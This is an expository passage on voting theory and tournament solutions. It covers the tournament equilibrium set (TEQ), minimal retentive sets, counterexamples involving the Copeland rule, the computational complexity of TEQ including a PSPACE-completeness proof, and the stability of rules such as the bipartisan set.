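Brandt and colleagues proved that every tournament has a unique minimal retentive set for the top cycle. Suppose, for contradiction, that B and C are two such sets with no common member, and that some c₀ in C beats some b₀ in B. The proof uses two facts about the top cycle of any group: its members beat all the others in the group, and any alternative in the group that beats one of its members belongs to it.

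- The top cycle of D(b₀) lies in B, so it does not contain c₀. Some member b₁ of this top cycle therefore beats c₀.
- Now b₁ is a dominator of c₀ outside C, so some c₁ in the top cycle of D(c₀) beats it, and c₁ belongs to C. If c₁ also beat b₀, it would be in D(b₀) and would have to lose to b₁. So b₀ beats c₁.
- By the same reasoning, some c₂ in the top cycle of D(c₁) beats b₀ and loses to b₁. The next alternative, c₃, beats b₁ and loses to b₀, and so on.

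Each new alternative in this sequence belongs to C, and none appears twice. For example, c₀ must beat c₂. Otherwise c₂ would dominate c₀, and since c₂ beats c₁, it would be in the top cycle of D(c₀). But b₁ beats c₂ and is also in D(c₀), so b₁ would be in that top cycle too, which is impossible because b₁ is outside C.

Arguments of this kind show that each alternative in the sequence beats those an odd number of places before it and loses to those an even number of places before it, so it differs from all of them. C would then have infinitely many members, which is impossible.

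### The top-cycle-based rule

This theorem implies that the rule we get from the top cycle is monotonic and stable in every tournament, and that it can be computed in polynomial time. The earlier result on set-monotonicity implies that the rule is also Kelly-strategyproof when voters rank all the alternatives without ties.

Applying the construction to the top cycle gives a rule whose winners always belong to the top cycle. The set of winners is TEQ-retentive because TEQ selects only from the top cycle of any group. It therefore contains a minimal TEQ-retentive set, and so at least one TEQ winner. The rule can be more selective than the uncovered set. In the seven-alternative tournament that Brandt and colleagues use to illustrate the rule in *Tournament Solutions*, it selects only p, q and r, whereas the uncovered set also contains s.

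It can also select an alternative that every voter considers worse than another. Take the earlier election in which three voters rank p, q, r and s in the orders p q s r, q s r p, and r p q s. Keep these orders and add y and z below the four for the first voter, above them for the second, and on either side for the third:

| Voter | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | p, q, s, r, y, z |
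| 2 | y, z, q, s, r, p |
| 3 | z, r, p, q, s, y |

The four original alternatives all beat y, y beats z, and z beats all four. The rule therefore selects y, z and the top cycle of the four, which contains all four. It selects s even though all three voters prefer q to s, whereas TEQ selects only the other five alternatives.

The top-cycle-based rule also violates composition-consistency in this example. From p, q, r and s alone, it selects p, q and r, so if it were composition-consistent, it would not select s when the four form a block. The rule does satisfy the weaker condition that changing the results within a block affects neither the winners outside it nor whether the block has a winner.

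TEQ is the only composition-consistent rule obtained by this operation. If S is not TEQ, S and S° select different sets from some tournament T. When y and z are added to T as before, composition-consistency would require S° to select from the block T whatever S° selects from T alone, but S° selects what S selects from T. This conflict does not arise for TEQ because S and S° make the same choices when S is TEQ.

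When coin flips decide every pairwise comparison in a large tournament, the rule based on the top cycle almost always selects every alternative. The top cycle of each alternative's dominators almost always contains all of those dominators, so the new rule makes the same choice as the top cycle. Its advantages over TEQ are its guaranteed properties and ease of computation, but it is somewhat less selective.

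### Two separate sets under the Copeland rule

Uniqueness fails if we start from the Copeland rule. Brandt and colleagues show this with a tournament of 70 alternatives. Seven of them, a₀ to a₆, form a set A. The other 63 form a set B, divided into seven groups of nine, B₀ to B₆. The subscripts wrap around, so 0 follows 6.

- Each alternative in A beats the next three in A.
- Each group in B beats the next three groups, and within a group each alternative beats the next four.
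- Groups Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₃ beat aᵢ, which beats the other five groups.

The dominators of a₀ are a₄, a₅, a₆ and the members of B₀ and B₃. Among these 21 alternatives, a₅ loses only to a₄ and has 19 wins, while a₆ is second with 18. The Copeland rule therefore selects only a₅ from D(a₀), and by symmetry it selects only aᵢ₊₅ from D(aᵢ). Moving five places at a time passes through all seven alternatives in A, so A is a minimal retentive set.

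Let b be any member of B₀. It has 36 dominators, and the middle column below gives their victories over one another.

| Dominators of b | Victories among them | Victories after b beats B₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Each member of B₄ | 27 | no longer dominators |
| a₁ | 24 | 24 |
| Each of a₂, a₃, a₅, a₆ | 24 | 15 |
| Each member of B₅ | 19 | 19 |
| Each member of B₆ | 10 | 10 |
| Each of four members of B₀ | at most 3 | at most 3 |

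The Copeland rule selects all nine members of B₄ from D(b). Likewise, it selects the members of B₁ from D(x) for every x in B₄. Repeating this step moves four groups at a time and reaches all seven groups. So B is also a minimal retentive set, and the new rule selects all 70 alternatives.

Now let b beat all nine members of B₄, with every other result unchanged. As the last column shows, the Copeland rule then selects only a₁ from D(b). Any retentive set that contains b must therefore contain a₁, and so all of A. A is still a minimal retentive set, because the change affects results among the dominators of only one member of A, a₄, and a₂ still has the most victories there. So b is no longer a winner, although it has nine more victories than before.

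The rest of B is no longer selected either. Among the dominators of each member of B₄, b now has the most victories, with 32. Every other group leads to B₄, which leads to b, and b leads to A. The new rule therefore selects only the seven members of A, so giving one winner additional victories has eliminated all 63 members of B.

The Copeland rule is monotonic but its S° is not, so S° does not always inherit monotonicity from S. Both conditions of the inheritance theorem fail here, because minimal retentive sets are not unique and the Copeland rule lacks the strong superset property.

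The example depends on the size of the groups because the Copeland rule counts a victory over each of nine similar alternatives separately. If each group had only one member, a₁ would have four victories among the dominators of b and the member of B₄ only three, so B would not be retentive. Groups of five are large enough, giving 15 victories against 14, so the construction also works with 42 alternatives.

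TEQ has only one minimal retentive set in the 70-alternative tournament. The tournament consists of 14 blocks of at most nine alternatives each, and both numbers are within the range where uniqueness holds.

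## How hard is it to compute?

Deciding whether TEQ selects a given alternative is PSPACE-complete, as Dickey and Terzoglou proved in November 2026. For almost two decades before that, researchers knew only that the problem was NP-hard and could be solved in polynomial space.

These terms sort problems by the resources an algorithm needs as the input grows. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as n³. NP contains the problems where a short certificate lets anyone check a "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. PSPACE, which includes all of NP, contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and at least as hard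 as every other problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms and that PSPACE-complete problems don't even have short certificates.

### The direct algorithm

We can compute TEQ directly from its definition. We apply TEQ to the dominators of each alternative, which repeats the procedure on a smaller set, and then read off the winners from the contestation graph.

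The algorithm needs little memory because it can finish one set of dominators, record the answer and reuse the space for the next. At any moment it is working on a sequence of nested sets, each smaller than the one before, so there are at most n sets for n alternatives. Each set needs one graph with at most n² possible arrows. At one bit per arrow, the graphs take at most about n³ bits in total, or 125 megabytes for 1,000 alternatives.

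The algorithm can take exponential time because it calls itself exactly once for every chain in the tournament, counting the empty chain as the initial call. Suppose it goes from the whole tournament to the dominators of a, then to the dominators of b among those, then to the dominators of c among what remains. Each new alternative beats all the earlier ones, so c, b, a is a chain. If the whole tournament is a chain of n alternatives, so is every subset, and the algorithm makes 2ⁿ calls even though the winner is obvious. Stopping whenever there is a Condorcet winner would avoid this in a chain, but not in tournaments that are merely close to one.

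The set is easy to compute for elections with few alternatives, because a tournament with 14 alternatives has at most 16,384 chains and one with 24 has fewer than 17 million.

### The first proof of hardness

Brandt and colleagues proved NP-hardness with a construction based on satisfiability. In this NP-complete problem, each clause lists three statements of the form "p is true" or "p is false", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of truth values makes at least one statement in every clause correct. Their proof starts with a simpler version for the Banks set.

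The simpler tournament has an alternative d and a series of layers. Odd layers contain three alternatives, one for each statement in a clause, and even layers contain a single separator. Each layer also has a guard, which beats d and every member of the other layers but loses to the members of its own. If a chain headed by d misses a layer, that layer's guard can be added on top, so the chain isn't maximal. A maximal chain headed by d must therefore contain at least one alternative from every layer. Such a chain can't contain two contradictory statements, because they form a cycle with any separator between them. So d belongs to the Banks set exactly when we can choose one statement from each clause without contradiction, which means that the clauses are satisfiable.

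For TEQ, Brandt and colleagues insert extra layers between the clauses, so a formula with m clauses yields a tournament with 12m − 7 alternatives. If the formula is unsatisfiable, d is outside the Banks set and therefore outside TEQ. If it is satisfiable, an induction over the layers shows that TEQ selects d.

A chain is a short certificate that its top member is in the Banks set if no alternative beats every member of the chain. TEQ has no obvious certificate of this kind. In the first version of the proof, from November 2007, Brandt and colleagues already suspected that deciding membership in TEQ might be harder than any problem in NP.

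### Faster methods in practice

The same work includes a heuristic that avoids most of the recursion. It starts with the alternatives that have the most victories, since these have the fewest dominators, and keeps adding serious challengers until there are no more. It then returns the components of the resulting graph that no arrow enters from outside. Brandt and colleagues compared its average running time with that of the direct algorithm on ten tournaments of each type. In the orderly tournaments, alternatives have a fixed ranking, and the higher-ranked one wins each pairing with probability 0.8.

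| Alternatives | Type of tournament | Direct algorithm | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Coin flips | 0.48 s | 0.09 s |
| 100 | Coin flips | 53 s | 9.6 s |
| 150 | Coin flips | 1,166 s | 210 s |
| 50 | Orderly | 13.9 s | 0.01 s |
| 100 | Orderly | 18,416 s | 8.5 s |
| 150 | Orderly | more than 24 hours | 1,273 s |

For random tournaments generated by coin flips, the running time closely follows the number of chains. These tournaments have on average about 1 million chains with 50 alternatives, 115 million with 100 and 2.5 billion with 150, so each call took roughly half a microsecond. Orderly tournaments contain many more chains, which is why the direct algorithm needed over five hours for 100 alternatives. The heuristic helps most on orderly tournaments, which are also closer to real elections.

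The heuristic is guaranteed to be correct only if minimal retentive sets are unique. It happens to give the right answer for the 24-alternative counterexample, where both halves contain alternatives with the most victories. We can make it fail by adding six new alternatives that form a chain. Each beats a different one of the six members of Y that have only 11 dominators, and loses to all the other original alternatives. The new alternatives don't change the serious challengers within X or Y, so both remain minimal retentive sets. But the alternatives with the most victories are now all in X, so the heuristic returns only X.

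Another method works whether or not minimal retentive sets are unique. *On the Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Composition-Consistent Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Brill and Seedig, 2011) gives an algorithm that repeatedly splits the tournament into smaller blocks of similar alternatives, which takes quadratic time. Because TEQ is composition-consistent, it then has to be computed only on the tournaments between blocks. If the largest of these has δ alternatives, and computing TEQ on a tournament of that size takes at most f(δ) steps, the total time is on the order of n² + (n − 1)f(δ).

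The speedup depends on δ, which can be as large as n. Brandt and colleagues simulated elections in which voters and candidates are random points in a square and voters prefer closer candidates. With 150 candidates and 500 voters, δ was about half the number of candidates on average. A rule that takes 2ⁿ steps would then run about 2.5 × 10²⁰ times faster, but it would still need more than 10²⁴ steps. With more voters, δ fell towards zero because the majority preferences increasingly formed a single chain.

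### Seven voters are enough

The NP-hardness proof specifies a tournament, and an arbitrary tournament may take many voters to produce. The proof therefore leaves open whether TEQ is easier to compute when few voters rank many alternatives, as when someone combines the results of several search engines. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017) showed in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* that computing TEQ is NP-hard for any fixed number of voters of seven or more.

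The victories in the hard tournaments can be divided into four groups. For each of the first three groups, there are two voters whose rankings both match the victories in that group and disagree with each other on every other pair. Together, these six voters produce a lead of two votes for every victory in the three groups and a tie everywhere else. The victories in the fourth group contain no cycle, so a seventh voter can rank the alternatives consistently with all of them. This voter breaks the ties and cannot overturn a lead of two. For the Banks set, two pairs of voters and a single voter suffice, so it is NP-hard to compute with five voters.

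### From formulas to tournaments

Dickey and Terzoglou, who state that AI tools did most of the research work, start from a harder problem than satisfiability. A quantified Boolean formula specifies, for each variable in turn, whether the clauses must be satisfiable for both of its values (∀, "for all") or for at least one (∃, "there exists"). Deciding whether such a formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Their example is

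∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∃x₃ [(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)].

This formula is true because setting x₃ to true satisfies both clauses whatever x₁ is. For any formula, Dickey and Terzoglou construct a tournament in which TEQ selects a designated alternative, the output, exactly when the formula is true.

The construction gives each occurrence of a variable in a clause its own alternative, which we can call a token. A variable is true if all its tokens are kept and false if they are all removed. This applies to negated occurrences too, so "not x₁" is true when its token is missing.

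Each clause has six alternatives: three tokens, two helpers and an output. For the first clause in the example, the output beats the tokens, the tokens beat the helpers, and the helpers beat the output. If at least one token remains, the three groups form a cycle, and TEQ selects the best member of each group, including the output. If no token remains, one helper beats both the other helper and the output, so TEQ selects only that helper. TEQ therefore selects the output exactly when at least one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is true.

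The second clause is false only if x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false. In that case, two of the clause's tokens remain, and together with the two helpers and the output they form Schwartz's five-alternative tournament. The output takes the position of d, so TEQ does not select it. For every other combination of truth values, TEQ selects the output.

Two more alternatives connect each new clause to the earlier ones. One of them, called the test, loses to exactly the six alternatives of the new clause, or to whichever of them remain. The new clause's output is therefore a serious challenger of the test only if it would win within its own clause. The first clause's output needs this challenge to get back to the other winners, so it wins in the combined tournament only if every clause is true.

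### Two readers for each variable

The tournament so far can evaluate the clauses for one assignment of truth values. To handle a quantifier, we need the results for both values of a variable. Duplicating the tournament for every variable would double its size each time, so Dickey and Terzoglou use a single copy and add six alternatives around it, two of which are readers.

One reader loses to everything built so far, so its dominators include the whole inner tournament, which corresponds to setting the variable to true. TEQ is applied to these dominators to find the reader's serious challengers. The other reader beats the variable's tokens and loses to everything else in the inner tournament. Its dominators therefore include the inner tournament without those tokens, which corresponds to setting the variable to false. The recursion in TEQ's definition leaves the tokens out, so no separate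 step is needed to remove them.

The readers also lose to some of the alternatives added around the inner tournament, which must not distort the answers. For ∃, two alternatives u and v prevent this. Suppose we want to know what TEQ selects from a set A, but a reader's dominators also include an unwanted set B. Let u beat everything in A and B, let v beat u and everything in B, and let everything in A beat v. Then u is the only serious challenger of each member of A, v is the only serious challenger of u, and the serious challengers of v are the alternatives that TEQ selects from A. TEQ therefore selects these alternatives along with u and v, and nothing from B, whatever the results between A and B.

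The remaining step uses the contestation graph. If some alternative, called the root, can reach every other by following arrows, then the winners are exactly the alternatives that can reach the root.

For ∃, both readers have an arrow to the root. The output has an arrow to the "true" reader if it wins with the tokens present, and to the "false" reader if it wins without them. Either arrow gives the output a path to the root, so it needs to win in only one of the two cases.

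For ∀, the layer adds a new output with only one possible path to the root. The path runs from the new output to the "false" reader, then to a linking alternative, then to the old output, and finally to the "true" reader, which is the root. The first arrow exists only if the old output wins without the tokens, and the last exists only if the old output wins with them. The new output therefore wins only if the old output wins in both cases.

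For a formula with m clauses and n variables, the tournament has 8m + 6n − 2 alternatives: 6m for the clauses, 2(m − 1) for the connections between them, and 6n for the quantifiers. The example has two clauses and three variables, so its tournament has 32 alternatives.

### Following the example

The recursion starts with x₁, the outermost variable. Its two readers test whether the output of the x₂ layer wins, one with x₁'s tokens and one without. The readers for x₂ split each of these tests in two, and those for x₃ split them again, giving eight tests of the clauses.

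| x₁ | x₂ | Output wins if x₃ is true | Output wins if x₃ is false | Answer after ∃x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | Yes | No, the second clause fails | Yes |
| True | False | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False | True | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False | False | Yes | No, the first clause fails | Yes |

The next quantifier outwards, ∃x₂, requires one favourable answer for each value of x₁ and has two. ∀x₁ requires a favourable answer for both values and has them, so TEQ selects the output of the whole tournament. If all three quantifiers were ∀, TEQ would not select the output, because of the two failures in the table.

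All eight questions are about subsets of the same 32 alternatives. With 30 variables and 100 clauses, the tournament would have 978 alternatives, but the evaluation tree would have more than a billion endpoints.

Since the problem is PSPACE-complete, neither TEQ winners nor losers have short certificates that can be checked in polynomial time, unless NP equals PSPACE. An election official who used TEQ could publish all the pairwise results and still be unable, in general, to give a rejected candidate a proof that is practical to check.

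Dickey and Terzoglou know of no earlier PSPACE-completeness result for a rule that uses only who beats whom. With Alexandros Psomas, they had proved a similar result a few months earlier in *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (2026). Stable Voting is also recursive, but it uses the size of majorities. Determining its winner is PSPACE-hard even if we already know which two candidates could win. That proof suggested the strategy for TEQ but does not carry over directly, because it relies on the size of majorities, which TEQ ignores.

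### Why several minimal retentive sets are not to blame

TEQ is hard to compute even when there is only one minimal retentive set to find. Every subtournament of the hard tournaments contains an alternative with at most three dominators, and an alternative with at most four is enough to guarantee a unique minimal retentive set. The hardness therefore has a different cause from the failure of monotonicity, which depends on there being several minimal retentive sets.

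When a tournament has a unique minimal retentive set, it is still hard to find out which alternatives belong to it. The answer can depend on TEQ's choices from many smaller sets, all of which also have a unique minimal retentive set. If Schwartz's conjecture had been true, TEQ would have been stable and monotonic but just as hard to compute.

### Finding one winner

A committee may need only one winner, no matter which. In the hard tournaments, finding one is much easier than deciding whether a particular alternative is in TEQ. Dickey and Terzoglou show how to find a TEQ winner in quadratic time whenever some alternative has at most four dominators.

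If v has no dominators, it is the winner. If one of its dominators, c, beats all the others, then c is a winner. To see why, let R be the minimal retentive set:

- If R has only one member, that member is a Condorcet winner. It beats v and every other dominator of v, so it must be c.
- If R contains v, it also contains c, the only serious challenger of v.
- If R has several members but contains neither v nor c, it contains two or three of the other dominators of v. As in the proof of uniqueness, two of these form a captain edge, a pair that no alternative beats. But c beats both, which is a contradiction.

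In the remaining cases, three dominators of v form a circle, and the algorithm checks which pairs of dominators are captain edges in the whole tournament. In Schwartz's example, the dominators of e are a, c and d, which form a circle. TEQ selects all three from that set, but d is not a winner of the whole tournament, so the algorithm cannot safely pick one arbitrarily. The captain edges run from c to a and from a to d. The edge from d to c is not a captain edge, because b beats both. If e is a winner, all three of its dominators are too. Otherwise, the winners include both ends of at least one captain edge. Since a belongs to both captain edges, it is a winner in either case.

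If every subtournament has an alternative with at most four dominators, we can also use one winner to find the others. We start with a known winner, add its serious challengers, then add theirs, and continue until nothing new appears. The starting alternative must be a winner because it stays in the set. At each step, the algorithm finds the serious challengers by applying the same method to a smaller set. Every set it examines consists of the common dominators of some group of winners. With t winners, there are at most 2ᵗ such groups, so finding all the winners takes time on the order of 2ᵗn².

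With ten winners among 1,000 alternatives, this takes about a billion steps, which is feasible. With 40 winners, it takes about 10¹⁸. But the algorithm can stop early, and finding the first k winners takes time on the order of only 2ᵏ⁻¹n², so the difficulty depends on how many winners we want to find.

### How the number of dominators affects the difficulty

Suppose that every subtournament has an alternative with at most k dominators. The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a given alternative is a TEQ winner.

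| k | Deciding about a given alternative |
|---|---|
| 1 | Quadratic time |
| 2 | NP-hard |
| 3 or 4 | PSPACE-complete |

In all these cases, an algorithm can find one winner in quadratic time. This condition allows the other alternatives to have many dominators. In a chain, for example, every subtournament has an alternative with no dominators, but the bottom alternative loses to all the others.

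For k = 1, let b be the only dominator of a. If b has no dominators, it is the only winner. Otherwise, a is the only serious challenger of each alternative that beats b, because a beats everything except b. Following serious challengers leads from a to b, from b to the alternatives that TEQ selects from D(b), and from those back to a. The winners are therefore a, b and the alternatives selected from D(b). Finding them requires computing TEQ only on D(b), a smaller problem of the same type, so the recursion never branches. In Schwartz's example, c is the only dominator of a, and TEQ selects b from the dominators of c. The winners are a, c and b, as before.

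For k = 2, Dickey and Terzoglou use only the part of their construction that handles ∃, with different connections between the clauses. This encodes satisfiability, so the problem is NP-hard. The part that handles ∀ requires alternatives with three remaining dominators, so the PSPACE-completeness proof doesn't extend to k = 2. Nobody knows whether that case is PSPACE-complete, in NP or somewhere in between.

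### Comparison with the Banks and bipartisan sets

Woeginger proved in *Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize* that deciding whether a given alternative belongs to the Banks set is NP-complete. But Hudry showed in *A note on "Banks winners in tournaments are difficult to recognize"* (2004) that we can find some member in time proportional to the number of pairwise results in the tournament.

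A single pass through the alternatives finds a member of the Banks set. We start a chain with any alternative and go through the others in any order, putting each on top if it beats every member of the chain so far. Any alternative we leave out loses to some member of the chain, so no alternative beats the whole final chain, and the chain's top member is in the Banks set. In Schwartz's example, the order e, c, d, a, b produces the chain d, c, e, with d on top. Since d is in the Banks set but not in TEQ, this method doesn't solve the problem of finding a member of TEQ.

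The bipartisan set is much easier to compute. With n alternatives, the lottery that defines it consists of n probabilities that add up to one and satisfy n linear inequalities, one for each alternative that the lottery faces. Linear programming finds these probabilities in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for the minimal covering set also uses linear programming. Brandt and colleagues note that these algorithms may still be too slow for very large tournaments.

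| Rule | Deciding about a given alternative | Finding some winner |
|---|---|---|
| Bipartisan set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Minimal covering set | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Banks set | NP-complete | Linear in the number of pairwise results |
| TEQ | PSPACE-complete | Quadratic time if some alternative has at most four dominators; otherwise unknown |

These results describe the worst case. The tournaments behind the PSPACE-completeness proof encode formulas, and nothing suggests that ordinary elections resemble them. It is also unclear whether a small electorate could produce tournaments this hard. Dickey and Terzoglou show that TEQ remains PSPACE-complete even when the voters can be ordered so that the preference between any two alternatives changes at most twice, but their proof uses a number of voters that grows with the number of alternatives. For seven voters,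 the strongest known hardness result is still NP-hardness.

The other main open question is whether a TEQ winner can be found in polynomial time in every tournament. The quadratic method works for every tournament with at most ten alternatives, but fails for some larger ones, including the 24-alternative counterexample.

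## Which Condorcet-consistent rules are stable?

The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set are stable. The Copeland rule, the uncovered set, the Banks set, the minimal extending set and TEQ are not. Brandt's general method for building new rules from old ones connects several of these rules, and TEQ would have had a special place in it if Schwartz's conjecture had been true.

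### Brandt's method

Start with any tournament solution S. In *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments*, Brandt looks for sets of alternatives that pass two tests. We can call a set X S-stable if it passes both:

- Internal stability: S selects all of X when only the members of X are available.
- External stability: if any single outsider joins X, S does not select that outsider from the enlarged set.

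The first test means there is no reason to make X smaller, and the second means there is a reason to exclude each outsider. The new rule, written Ŝ, selects the members of every S-stable set that contains no smaller S-stable set.

The simplest useful starting rule drops an alternative only if it loses to all the others. Applied to X plus one outsider, the rule drops the outsider exactly when every member of X beats it, so the smallest stable set is the top cycle.

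If we start from the uncovered set, the second test is the condition that defines a covering set, and the method gives the minimal covering set. In the five-alternative example, the minimal covering set is {a, b, c}. The larger set {a, b, c, d} fails the first test because its uncovered set does not contain d.

The minimal extending set, which is built from the Banks set, is also {a, b, c} here. If d joins this set, the longest chain it heads is (d, c), and b beats both d and c. If e joins instead, a beats both members of the chain (e, b).

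### From the Copeland rule to the bipartisan set

The method does not work directly with the Copeland rule. Suppose x beats y, y beats z₁, z₂ and z₃, and these three all beat x and form a cycle. The Copeland rule selects only y, which has three wins, and no set passes both tests. For instance, {x, y, z₁} passes the first test but fails the second, because if the z that beats z₁ is added, it has two wins and the rule selects it.

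Alternative y leads because z₁, z₂ and z₃ count separately. Brandt therefore allows us to replace each alternative with a group whose members are all in symmetric positions, such as a circle of three. Replacing x and y with circles of three gives nine alternatives with four wins each, so the Copeland rule selects them all. In every tournament, exactly one set passes both tests after suitable replacements, and it is the bipartisan set. The group sizes also give the probabilities in the lottery that defines this set: 3/9 each for x and y, and 1/9 for each z.

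### Rules that the method leaves unchanged

Brandt and Harrenstein proved that a rule S is stable exactly when every tournament has a unique minimal S-stable set and S selects that set. Suppose S satisfies the strong superset property and the union property. By the strong superset property, removing all unchosen alternatives, or all but one, does not change S's choice, so that choice is S-stable. Now let Y be any S-stable set. S selects Y from Y together with any one outside alternative, so by the union property it also selects Y from the whole tournament.

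The method yields a new rule that is not always stable. If minimal S-stable sets are always unique, the rule has the union property. If it selects the same set from two groups, S does not choose any outsider from either group when that outsider is added to the set, so the set is also S-stable in the two groups combined. Dutta proved uniqueness when S is the uncovered set, and Brandt showed that the resulting rule, the minimal covering set, also has the strong superset property. Uniqueness fails when S is the Banks set.

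If Schwartz's conjecture were true, the method would leave TEQ unchanged. Brandt proved that the retentive sets would then be exactly the sets for which TEQ never selects an outside alternative added to the set. TEQ would also always lie within the minimal extending set, which would lie within both the Banks set and the minimal covering set. His proofs use induction on the number of alternatives, so these results do hold for up to 14 alternatives, where minimal retentive sets are unique. In the 24-alternative tournament, however, X and Y are two disjoint TEQ-stable sets.

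### The record of each rule

| Rule | Stable? | Smallest tournament in which stability fails |
|---|---|---|
| Top cycle | Yes | – |
| Top-cycle-based rule | Yes | – |
| Minimal covering set | Yes | – |
| Bipartisan set | Yes | – |
| Copeland rule | No | 4 alternatives |
| Uncovered set | No | 5 |
| Banks set | No | 5 |
| TEQ | No | Between 15 and 24 |
| Minimal extending set | No | At least 15; no explicit example |

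The bipartisan set is stable because only one lottery avoids an expected loss against every alternative. Removing alternatives outside the set does not change this lottery, so the set stays the same. If two groups of alternatives have the same bipartisan set, they also have the same lottery, which therefore avoids an expected loss against every alternative in their union.

The Copeland rule can fail stability with only four alternatives. Let a beat b, b beat c and c beat a, and let d beat b but lose to a and c. The rule selects a and c, with two wins each. If we remove the unselected alternative d, the rule also selects b.

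The uncovered set and the Banks set violate both the union property and the strong superset property in the five-alternative example. Both rules select a, b and c from {a, b, c, d} and from {a, b, c, e}, but they select a, b, c and d from all five alternatives.

### No stable rule fits inside the Banks set

TEQ and the minimal extending set are unstable for the same reason. Every stable rule must satisfy the first half of local reversal symmetry, which requires a losing alternative to win once all its results are reversed. Seedig reports that the Banks set violates this condition.

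The tournament used in the 2011 disproof of Schwartz's conjecture, with its parts A and B, is an example. If we add an alternative v that beats all of A and loses to all of B, v is in the same position as a member of A′ in the doubled tournament. So for every chain that v heads, some member of B beats the whole chain, and v is not in the Banks set. Reversing all of v's results puts v in the position of a member of B′, so it is still not in the Banks set.

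Any rule that selects only members of the Banks set must also reject v both times, so it cannot be stable. This applies to TEQ and to the minimal extending set, which Brandt and colleagues proved always lies within the Banks set.

The minimal extending set keeps part of the strong superset property. Brandt and colleagues showed that removing losing alternatives never makes a winner lose, though it may add new winners. The published counterexample to the rule's stability has about 10¹³⁶ alternatives. TEQ violates local reversal symmetry in a tournament with 13 alternatives. Brandt and colleagues searched by computer for a small tournament in which the minimal extending set also violates it, and found none.

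### Ties and Arrow's theorem

Some Condorcet-consistent rules also use the size of majorities, and allow ties. Many of them, including Kemeny's, Dodgson's and Nanson's, select exactly the undefeated alternatives whenever there are any. Brandt and Harrenstein proved that no such rule satisfies the strong superset property. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives a c b, two rank them b a c, and one ranks them c b a. Alternative a ties with b and beats c by five votes to one, while b loses to c, so only a is undefeated. Removing c makes both a and b undefeated, so both win.

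Stability also offers a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow showed that if there are at least three alternatives, no rule meets all four of these conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, ignores preferences about unavailable alternatives, has no dictator, and always chooses as if from a single ranking of the alternatives. Brandt and Harrenstein replace the last condition with stability. The top cycle, the minimal covering set and the bipartisan set meet all four of the revised conditions, with unanimity applied to choices between two alternatives. The drawback is that these rules choose a set, which may have several members.

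### How selective can a stable rule be?

Brandt and colleagues proved in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* that no stable rule selects fewer winners on average than the bipartisan set when a fair coin decides each result.

Every stable rule selects at least half of the alternatives on average. The bipartisan set selects exactly half, because it also satisfies the second half of local reversal symmetry, which requires that a selected alternative is no longer selected once all its results are reversed. Whether an alternative a is selected depends on the lottery for the tournament without a. If this lottery is more likely to pick an alternative that a beats than one that beats a, it is no longer optimal once a returns, so a must be in the bipartisan set. If the opposite is true, the lottery stays optimal and a is not in the set. The two probabilities are never equal, because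 the lottery's nonzero probabilities are proportional to an odd number of odd whole numbers, which have an odd sum. Reversing a's results swaps the two probabilities, so a is selected in exactly one of the two tournaments.

A stable rule therefore cannot choose fewer alternatives on average than the bipartisan set, whatever the total number of alternatives. It also cannot always choose from within the bipartisan set and sometimes choose fewer members. TEQ would have been stable if Schwartz's conjecture had been true, so it too could not have been more selective on average than the bipartisan set.

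The theorem allows a stable rule to leave out part of the bipartisan set. Brandt and colleagues constructed a stable and monotonic rule that rejects one alternative from a certain seven-alternative tournament in which each alternative beats three others, whereas the bipartisan set contains all seven. But this rule selects every alternative from any smaller tournament, so it is not Condorcet-consistent. The theorem's averages are taken over coin-flip tournaments, and it does not rank stable rules for other kinds of elections.

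### A characterisation of the bipartisan set

Brandt and colleagues also prove that the bipartisan set is the only tournament solution with these five properties:

- stability;
- composition-consistency;
- monotonicity;
- regularity, which requires selecting every alternative when all have the same number of victories;
- local reversal symmetry, in both halves.

Suppose a rule S has all five properties. The main step is to show that when the bipartisan set leaves out exactly one alternative, S also leaves out only that alternative. The four-alternative tournament above, where the bipartisan set leaves out only d, illustrates the argument.

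1. Replace each alternative other than d with a group whose size is proportional to its probability in the lottery, so that all of them have equally many victories among themselves. Composition-consistency lets us carry the result back afterwards. In the example, a, b and c already form a circle, so no replacement is necessary.
2. Alternative d now loses to more alternatives than it beats. Give it extra victories until it has exactly one more loss than wins. If S rejects d then, monotonicity implies that S rejected it before. In the example, d already has two losses and one win.
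3. Add an alternative f that beats the dominators of d and loses to d and everything d beats. All alternatives now have the same number of victories, two each in the example, so by regularity S selects them all.
4. Reverse the results of f. By local reversal symmetry, S now rejects f. Against the other alternatives, f has the same results as d, and it beats d. If S selected d, monotonicity would require S to select it even if d beat f. But d would then be in exactly the position where S rejects f, so S must reject d too.
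5. Remove f and d. The remaining alternatives have equally many victories, so S selects them all. By the strong superset property, S also selects exactly these alternatives when d is present.

If the bipartisan set leaves out several alternatives, this step applies to the set with each of them added separately. By the union property, S then selects the bipartisan set from the whole tournament, so it never selects an alternative outside that set. S and the bipartisan set both select half of the alternatives on average, so they must be the same rule.

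A second version replaces local reversal symmetry with selectivity. Among all rules with the other four properties, the bipartisan set is the unique most selective one.

At least two of the five properties are necessary. The rule that always selects every alternative has all of them except local reversal symmetry. Reversing every result in the tournament and then taking the bipartisan set gives a rule that selects the loser from any pair and has all of the properties except monotonicity. Brandt and colleagues do not know whether composition-consistency and regularity are necessary. In their computer experiments with up to seven alternatives, the other three properties were enough to single out the bipartisan set.

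### The bipartisan set or TEQ?

Brandt and colleagues consider their results a strong argument for the bipartisan set "if choice consistency is desired". The characterisation alone is unlikely to persuade a defender of TEQ, because one of its conditions is regularity, which TEQ violates and which the paper says lacks the normative appeal of the others. The limit on selectivity is harder to dismiss, since it depends only on stability.

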